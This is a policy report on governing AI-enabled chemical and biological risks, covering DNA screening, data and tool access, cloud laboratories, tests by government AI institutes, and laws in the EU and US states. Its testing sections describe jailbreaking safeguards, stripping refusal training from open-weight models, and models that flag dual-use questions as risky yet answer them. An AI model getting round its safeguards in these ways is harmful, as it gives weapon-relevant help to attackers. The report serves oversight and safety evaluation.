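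The British government published screening guidance in October 2024 for suppliers, makers of benchtop machines and their customers. It set a common standard, but because it was voluntary, careless companies could ignore it.

The European Commission proposed binding rules on 16 December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Most of the proposal is about helping European companies compete with American and Chinese ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *EU Biotech Act Unveiled* (2025). The Commission included biosecurity because some member states have no screening rules and the others' rules differ. Sellers of certain high-risk products and benchtop machines would have to screen and report. An advisory group would monitor new risks, including those from AI models used in biology, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The proposal would avoid the main weakness of the American policy, which regulates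 scientists through their grants, by placing duties directly on sellers. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree on a text before the proposal becomes law.

About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, ChinaTalk reports, so American and European rules would not cover a large part of the market. Customers could order from countries with weaker rules. Hopkins is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may have to meet American standards. A company that has installed a screening system for its exports might well use it for all its orders, though this doesn't apply to suppliers that sell only at home.

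### Sensitive data about pathogens

Governments could also restrict the data that AI models in biology learn from, but it is difficult to decide which data to restrict. The genomes of most known viruses have been public for years and can't be withdrawn. Data from new experiments on how particular changes affect a virus's ability to spread or cause disease are rarer, and a model could learn much more from them.

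In early 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five "biosecurity data levels", similar to the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Most data would stay open. Scientists would have to identify themselves to use more sensitive data, and could use the most sensitive data only in secure computing systems. The proposal focuses on new data because controls can still make a difference there. No government appears to have adopted it as law.

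Two pairs of US bills from September 2026 deal with data security in a different sense. One would require the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to protect systems that hold genetic data, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026). This would help keep outsiders from stealing the data, but it would not settle which scientists may use data on dangerous viruses or whether a company may train a model on that data.

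Developers can also leave sensitive data out of training, as the makers of Evo 2 did with viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. They found that the model then performed poorly on those viruses. Other researchers later found that further training could restore some of the missing ability. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder, but it offers less protection when anyone can download and alter the model.

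The results for language models are somewhat better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology before training several small models. The models kept their general abilities and resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, at least with as much extra training as the researchers tried. But they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, so filtering works best when that information is hard to find.

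Removing training data is poorly suited to chemistry because drug companies train models on toxicity data to reject harmful molecules early, as the program in Urbina's experiment normally did. A model trained without this data would be less useful for finding a poison, but also much less useful for making a safe medicine.

### Access to biological design tools

Under managed access, a developer keeps a tool on its own servers and decides who may use it. Anyone might be able to use the basic functions, while a scientist who wanted to work on dangerous viruses would have to prove an affiliation and explain the project. The developer can also keep records, withdraw access and fix problems in the tool, none of which it can do once people have their own copies.

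RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index in 2025 to help governments decide which tools should be under managed access. They rated tools by how much they could assist misuse and how easily people can obtain and use them. Rating these separately is sensible because a powerful tool that only a few specialists can run poses a different problem from a slightly weaker one that anybody can use. Most of the tools in the highest category were already fully open, so managed access would come too late for them. Governments could still use the ratings to decide which new tools to examine before release.

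Scientists object that restrictions slow the work that protects people from disease. In January 2020, the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese researchers published the genome of the new coronavirus. Researchers who must apply for access might lose weeks, and those in poorer countries, who often see new outbreaks first, may find it hardest to prove their credentials to a foreign committee. Restricting a tool also makes it harder for other scientists to check its results.

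Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that attach to them, in May 2024. At first, outsiders could use it only through a website that limited what they could do, mainly for commercial reasons. Many scientists protested that they couldn't test the published claims. Six months later the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights, and other groups soon published open models of similar quality. Managed access may delay wider access by only a few months unless a developer's main competitors adopt the same restrictions.

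The objection is strongest against broad controls on genomes or general protein tools, which thousands of laboratories use every day. It is weaker against a review of a few new datasets on what makes viruses spread between people. Few vaccine projects need those data immediately, and an emergency procedure could release them during an outbreak. Governments would still have to staff the review well enough to answer quickly.

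### Laboratories for hire

A cloud laboratory might need fewer skilled people than an ordinary one, which makes its customer checks important. Hindustan Times reports that earlier this year OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. Over six rounds of experiments, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a standard protein. It cut the cost of the ingredients from $698 to $422 per gram of protein, although people still had to keep the laboratory running.

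A cloud laboratory has more information about a customer's work than a DNA supplier does. It receives the instructions, handles the materials and records the results, so its staff could ask why a customer wants a particular experiment and refuse to run it. But the instructions do not state the experiment's purpose, which the customer may regard as a trade secret. The OPCW's specialists on AI have recommended monitoring these laboratories.

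The cloud laboratory industry is still small enough for governments to deal with one company at a time. A RAND paper catalogued 15 such organisations worldwide, according to a summary by the Longterm Wiki. Governments could ask each one to identify customers, screen the DNA and chemicals used in experiments, and keep records. Most countries do not yet have laws that impose these duties specifically on cloud laboratories, so safeguards depend largely on what each company chooses to do.

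Export law was designed for sellers who ship equipment abroad, and SIPRI (2025) sees cloud laboratories as a new business model that challenges it. A British company needs a licence to sell a controlled fermenter to a customer overseas. If that customer rents time on a fermenter in Britain instead, the machine never leaves the country, but the customer may still obtain much of what the control was meant to withhold.

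In such a case, information crosses the border. If it is controlled know-how, the usual licensing rules apply, and the UK government's *Export of technology* explains that the customer's location matters, not their nationality. Shipping the organism or chemical that the experiment produced would be an ordinary export. It is less clear whether the rules apply if the laboratory only followed the customer's instructions and sent back a measurement. To close that gap, a government could require a licence for remote use of listed equipment, but it would first have to decide whether the laboratory or the customer is the exporter.

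In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed restrictions on American investment in foreign biotechnology, including cloud laboratory infrastructure and certain computational tools, according to the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* (2026). Comments on the proposal are due by 7 December. The restrictions could slow the growth of cloud laboratories in rival countries, but they would not require any laboratory to check its customers.

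### Chemicals

Chemistry has no close equivalent of DNA screening. Screeners can often tell what a long DNA sequence is for, but many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, pesticides or medicines. Governments therefore control the most sensitive chemicals, ask sellers to watch for suspicious purchases and try to prevent theft. Britain, for example, requires members of the public to have a licence to buy certain poisons and ingredients for explosives.

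Until 2023 the United States ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme to protect chemical sites from theft and attack. It began in 2007 and covered about 3,300 high-risk sites, according to Chemistry World. Companies that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to write security plans and admit government inspectors. They also had to vet staff for links to terrorism, according to Kinnard and Santana's *The US government is eager to restore powers to keep*. The programme did not control ordinary sales, but it made it harder to steal chemicals or get them by taking a job at a plant.

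The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the summer break. CISA, which ran the programme, could no longer enforce its rules. Four months later, the agency estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals and that it had been unable to check about 36,000 workers against the terrorist database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. At that pace, the number of unchecked workers would have passed 350,000 by the end of November 2026.

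The chemical-safety company 3E reports that industry groups and police organisations have asked for the programme back, and that Representative Laurel Lee tried to revive it through an amendment to the annual defence bill. The programme was still lapsed in November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*. CISA can advise companies that want help, but it cannot make companies write a security plan or let inspectors in.

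## What do government AI institutes test, and what have they found?

Government AI institutes test the advice that AI could give, whereas controls on DNA, laboratories and chemicals cover the things a weapon-maker has to obtain. The institutes measure how much general language models know about chemistry and biology, how well the models can guide laboratory work, and how easily a user can get past the safeguards.

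The British institute has found that the best models beat scientists with doctorates on written tests, and its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published little about chemistry or biology. Companies have repaired safeguards after government tests. No chemical or biological finding by either institute is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release.

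### Two institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in the first week of November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The American institute is part of NIST, the agency that will also check DNA-screening systems. Neither institute can order a company to do anything.

The British and American governments both narrowed the missions of their AI institutes but kept chemical and biological weapons within them. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with new instructions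 to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Since then, the federal government has focused more on cybersecurity. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways to evaluate advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). By late October the administration had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Nearly all its published work appeared under the older name.

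### How a test runs

The cheapest tests are sets of questions. UK AISI has two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Keeping the questions private matters because developers train models on public text, which may include the answers to a published exam.

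Testers normally give a model each task ten times, because its answers vary. Other language models then mark the answers. This is much faster than human marking, but the marking models can make mistakes, and UK AISI is still working on ways to check them.

In longer tasks, a model must write a complete protocol (step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure). UK AISI scores these out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks something essential and would fail. Scientists then carried out some of the protocols in a laboratory to check whether the scores matched the results.

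Agent tasks test whether a model can complete a whole series of steps. In one, the model has to find genetic sequences in online databases and combine them into a design for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that genetic engineers use.

Other tests use photographs of problems beginners run into, such as a contaminated dish or a confusing instrument reading. These tests are closer to real laboratory work than written questions are, although a beginner would still have to take a useful photograph.

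The slowest and most informative tests are trials with novices, like the one Active Site ran in 2025.

To test safeguards, testers pose as attackers and try to make the system give answers that its developer forbids. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and one that works for a wide range of harmful requests is a universal jailbreak. Testers usually measure the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to find one.

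### Why testers get models with weaker safeguards

When a model refuses to answer, testers learn about its safeguards but not about what it knows. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI explained in May 2026. Testing these versions shows what an attacker could gain if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

Developers of commercial AI systems usually train the model to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters that check questions and answers. In July 2026, CAISI measured the general and cyber abilities of three American models with the filters off but the refusal training still in place. For its safeguard tests, it used American models with the filters on, as ordinary customers get them. Turning off only the filters works well for testing mathematics or programming. In biology, the model might still refuse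 the most revealing questions, so testers would need a version without refusal training to measure its knowledge.

Some of the work is secret for good reasons. To judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon, testers may need to compare it with what governments know from old weapons programmes, intelligence and defence research. A list of test questions with correct answers would also help an attacker, and a public ranking would show which model to choose. CAISI's agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings, and UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. This secrecy means outside scientists can't check whether the questions were sensible or the marking was right.

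### The TRAINS taskforce and AI 800-1

The American institute is a small office in NIST, which is mainly a measurement agency, so it has to borrow expertise on weapons. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy, including ten of Energy's national laboratories, and from the National Institutes of Health. CAISI says specialists from across the government may take part in evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. TRAINS does not seem to have published any chemical or biological results of its own.

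NIST also drafted guidance for developers, called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* and numbered AI 800-1. The first draft came out in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. It advises a developer to:

- estimate what a planned model could do before building it, partly by looking at similar models
- decide in advance how much risk is acceptable
- protect the weights from theft
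- measure the risk of misuse, and release the model only once safeguards are adequate
- watch for misuse after release and tell the public how it manages the risk

The second draft, published five days before President Trump took office, added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse and a recommendation that developers consider "marginal risk", which is essentially uplift. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have finished it. NIST has since published another document in the series, AI 800-4, on what happens after a model is in use.

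### What the British tests found

UK AISI first published test results in 2024, from an April exercise on publicly available models that included chemistry and biology. For the next year and a half, it shared its findings mainly inside government and with AI companies. In December 2025, having tested more than 30 systems, it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute said the public needed clear information about a fast-moving technology. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as the first public overview of two years of testing.

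| Test | Experts' score | Best models | When a model first beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% higher, or about 61% | Early 2024 |
| Advice on failed experiments | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Almost 90% higher, or roughly 83% in biology | Mid-2024 |
| Problems shown in photographs | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Higher than the experts | Mid-2025 |

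Models did less well on the general chemistry questions than on the biology ones but were catching up quickly. They first wrote workable protocols in late 2024. Designing a complete plasmid was still too hard, because they could find the pieces but often failed to join them in the right order. That result is a year old, and *ABC-Bench* has since shown that AI agents do well on similar tasks.

The most useful result for judging uplift comes from a study in which non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable protocol compared with those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the AI group.

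This effect is much larger than the one Active Site found, but the two results are consistent because Active Site's volunteers also had to physically carry out the plan.

UK AISI also ran its own laboratory studies. It reported that novices with a language model could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures and no comparison with novices who had no model. The link between use and success is hard to interpret, because persistent people may both use the model more and do better work.

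The institute compared the safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get forbidden biological answers from the earlier system with a publicly known method. The later one took more than seven hours and a new method. That is a big improvement, and a novice would need much longer. But a serious group could easily spend a few days on an attack, and once somebody shares a method, others can use it until the company fixes the flaw.

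The improvement was also uneven. Safeguards against biological misuse were among the strongest, and the testers usually found it much easier to get other kinds of harmful answers. The report gives no separate time for chemical weapons, so it is unclear how much of the improvement extends to them. Protection depended on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards, and more capable models were not reliably better protected.

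Open-weight models are the weakest point because users can cheaply remove their refusal training and run them without filters. UK AISI cites outside estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so strong safeguards on closed models might give governments less than a year before open models catch up.

The report doesn't name the companies or models in these results, so hospitals, universities and members of parliament can't use it to find out which products are safest. It does show how fast the leading systems are changing.

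### What the American tests found

CAISI has published several reports on Chinese open-weight models. It evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those questions test general scientific ability, which an attacker would need, but the evaluation did not test weapons-related biology or chemistry.

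CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the strongest open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months earlier. CAISI put a private set of sensitive biological questions to GLM-5.2 and several other models. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than other Chinese models but far more than American ones, and it gave more relevant detail than the American models. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

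The test measured whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. A model that confidently gave useless advice would therefore score worse than one that knew more but refused. CAISI also points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Even if GLM-5.2 had scored well, a determined attacker could have done this, so the score would have been reassuring only about ordinary users.

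The two institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The results published in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cover only cyberattacks. They came out four days before Moonshot AI was due to publish the model's weights. If the institutes had also tested for biological risks, that would probably have been the best time to warn governments about them.

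On 28 October 2026, the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test of 600 questions that could serve either honest research or a harmful project, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. CAISI and other government specialists helped decide what the questions should cover, under a research agreement from February 2025 (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). The government chose chemistry as the first subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

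Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions. On average, the models answered about half correctly, and the best scored about 67%. They often identified a question as having a possible harmful use and then answered it anyway. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, contrary to what Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected.

DualChem fills a gap, because published tests have mostly been about biology. Still, like other exams, it can't show how much a novice would gain. Governments also have reason to check the results themselves, because Scale sells testing services and Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

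### Published results and private ones

In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and both reports included biology. Since then, most information about joint tests of American models has come from the companies, in the system cards they publish with new models. For example, Anthropic stated in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that both institutes had tested the model for chemical, biological and other catastrophic risks before release, but it did not give their results.

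| Tests | Public information on chemistry and biology | Still private |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, more than 30 systems by late 2025 | Combined scores, the protocol study, times to break two systems' safeguards | Names of the models, the questions, most of the laboratory results |
| CAISI, more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | A few reports | Results for unreleased models, any classified work |
| Joint tests of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | That they took place and what they covered | The institutes' findings |
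| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | How readily it answered sensitive biological questions | The questions, and whether the answers were correct |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | None | Any biological or chemical tests that took place |

In June 2026 the Trump administration told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The administration apparently ordered the pause because it was concerned that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again where possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe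 Chinese models.

The pause was partial, since the reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story in La Nación.

The American government has good reason to keep individual questions and answers secret, but it is less clear why it could not publish combined scores. The British government published such scores without naming a model or revealing a task.

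### Who can refuse a test

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the American institute (now CAISI) in August 2024, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, and the institute renegotiated the earlier agreements to match its new instructions. All the agreements are voluntary, and Meta was not named in either announcement.

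CAISI can test a Chinese company's open-weight model without the company's permission by downloading the weights. But by then everyone else can download them too, and CAISI's findings can't prevent the release.

Britain's position is weaker because it has no major AI developer of its own. UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements, and its access to models can depend on the American government as well as the companies. In September 2026 there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. UK AISI said in a letter that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model Mythos 5.1.

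In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He was "very confident" that testing would continue but accepted that nobody could count on permanent access to another country's technology. The article adds that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

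The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" in June 2026 on foreigners using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Pre-deployment testing in Britain therefore depends partly on whether the US government lets foreigners use American models, as well as on the skill of the institute's scientists.

Testing time is also limited. The June executive order calls for a voluntary system in which companies give the government access to models up to 30 days before a wider release, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft. The order is mainly about cybersecurity. If the same period applied to biology, testers could run question sets and attack safeguards before release, but a laboratory trial as long as Active Site's would have to continue afterward or use an older model.

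### Have the tests changed anything?

Government testing has had its clearest effect on companies' safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that UK AISI had been testing its protections against biological misuse since May, including those for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and some led OpenAI to change its software, its filters or how it enforced its rules. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak.

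These useful results come from both companies' own detailed accounts, and they concern faults that a developer can fix without withdrawing a product. A finding that a model contained too much dangerous knowledge would be harder to act on, because the company might have to retrain the model, restrict access to it or cancel its release.

No such case is public, but one could have happened, since the institutes report privately to developers and a company could postpone a launch without saying why. The tests may also have simply confirmed what OpenAI and Anthropic already believed when they strengthened their safeguards in 2025.

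The American government might have more influence as a customer. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems during purchasing. The government could refuse to buy a model with poor biological safeguards. This would affect companies that want federal contracts, but not a foreign laboratory that gives its model away.

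### Money, staff and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CAISI has also lost other staff. With so few people, it would struggle to test every major model for cyberattack capabilities and also do slow biological work, so its reliance on TRAINS and on partners such as Scale is more understandable.

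Two former officials told the Associated Press that in the autumn, CAISI's officials were asked to also report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that decisions with such large public consequences "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could be true, but outsiders will struggle to detect interference while the reports stay secret.

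The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISI. A spokeswoman had earlier told the Wall Street Journal, when asked about the June pause, that the president's AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies. CAISI argues that voluntary agreements let it share information with developers, who then improve their products. The repairs to safeguards support that argument, but they don't show what would happen if a company disagreed with a finding.

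The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises AI safety claims for resting on tests by the developers themselves or by firms they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Such a body would help with most kinds of testing, but for chemical and biological weapons, private testers lack governments' access to secret knowledge about how real weapons programmes succeeded or failed.

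On 24 October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in support, including £100 million from the government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will be an independent non-profit, separate from UK AISI, and will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

The remaining £200 million will come from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly as computing, model credits and technical support, according to the fuller text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Better vaccines would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. But the British government will now depend on the two companies for much of its new biosecurity lab as well as for access to the models it tests, which could make it more reluctant to publish findings that embarrass them.

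## Which national laws make AI developers deal with this risk?

The European Union and California already have binding laws that make the biggest AI developers deal with chemical and biological misuse. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. EU law requires developers to reduce the risk, while the state laws mainly require them to publish their own safety plans and keep to them. The US federal government and Britain rely on voluntary arrangements. China has binding rules for chatbots, but its guidance on weapons is mostly voluntary.

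| Rule | Which developers | What they must do | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Those whose general-purpose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, or that the Commission designates | Assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
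| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Those with models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise risk assessments, report incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, with faster incident reports and a registration duty | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
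| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Auditors, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Voluntary: internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | The auditor | None |
| China's rules on generative AI | Companies that offer services to the public in China | Pass a security assessment; guidance on weapons is mostly voluntary | The Cyberspace Administration | Can include suspension of the service |
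| United Kingdom | None | Voluntary testing | UK AISI, by agreement | None |

### The European Union

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can add others, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. The Act's usual exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk.

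The EU AI Act states developers' duties in general terms. When the European Commission explained them to the press, it gave lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons as an example of systemic risk, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, sets out the duties in more detail. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, according to the Georgetown University think tank CSET: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.

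For each of these four risks, the developer has to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It then tests the model, and the Code lists human uplift studies as one possible method. When the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something or users get around the safeguards. It may not release the model until the risk is acceptable.

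This is the strongest requirement in the rules compared here, but the Code does not specify how much uplift is too much. Developers set their own levels and decide what is acceptable, although they have to justify both to the AI Office.

Signing the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, a company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must show the European Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

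The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. But the AI Office needs people who can tell a good biological risk assessment from a bad one. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

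### American federal policy

The United States briefly had a binding federal reporting rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies developing models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found, including on biological weapons, but they did not have to pass any test. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

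The biosecurity section of Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for federally funded institutions to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders, which became policy in November 2026, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The plan also directed CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. None of this required AI developers to do anything, and the early access to models in his June 2026 order is also voluntary.

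On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. An auditor could expose a company that ignored its own biological safeguards. But no court can enforce the accord, and a company that left would lose little except goodwill.

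In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the largest AI models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, or any other law that makes developers manage this risk.

The administration has also tried to limit state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself. Congress could still override them, although in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

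### California, New York and Illinois

All three states define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

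The casualty threshold matters because a small attack can do great harm without reaching it. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Under the casualty threshold alone, a developer could leave a similar attack out of its risk assessment.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is close to the idea of uplift, but it works less well when a model combines public facts in a new way, because a developer could argue that every fact was already public and a regulator could reply that the combination was not.

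California's law applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they measure dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and protect unreleased weights. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside testers were involved. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about a model and report serious incidents, but the law's civil penalty applies only to the large developers.

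The law also protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. This protection could matter more than the fines, because outsiders cannot see most of what a company knows about its model.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a chemical or biological attack that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. After negotiations with the governor, an amendment signed in March 2026 replaced this ban with rules close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the two states require identical frameworks and release reports.

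New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts before they can operate an advanced model in the state. They must share the cost of the office that supervises them, and this steady income should help it hire specialists.

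Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first in the country to require independent safety audits of advanced AI developers. Under the Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

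The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit.

### One release under two laws

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a chatbot using 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The company has signed the EU Code and plans to release the model in Europe and California on the same day.

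A company that learns during training that its model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. Under the Code, it has to finalise its safety framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. California requires the company to publish its framework, but lets it remove details that would reveal trade secrets or endanger the public.

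Before release, tests with the safeguards off show that the model substantially helps novices plan how to make a known biological weapon. With the safeguards on, the company's testers need two days to find a jailbreak that works on most biological questions.

In the EU, the company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the jailbreak makes it hard to argue that it is. If the company decides the risk is too high, it must delay the release or limit who can use the model, improve the safeguards, and assess the risk again. Its report to the AI Office has to explain why the risk is now acceptable and include the test results, with at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant test.

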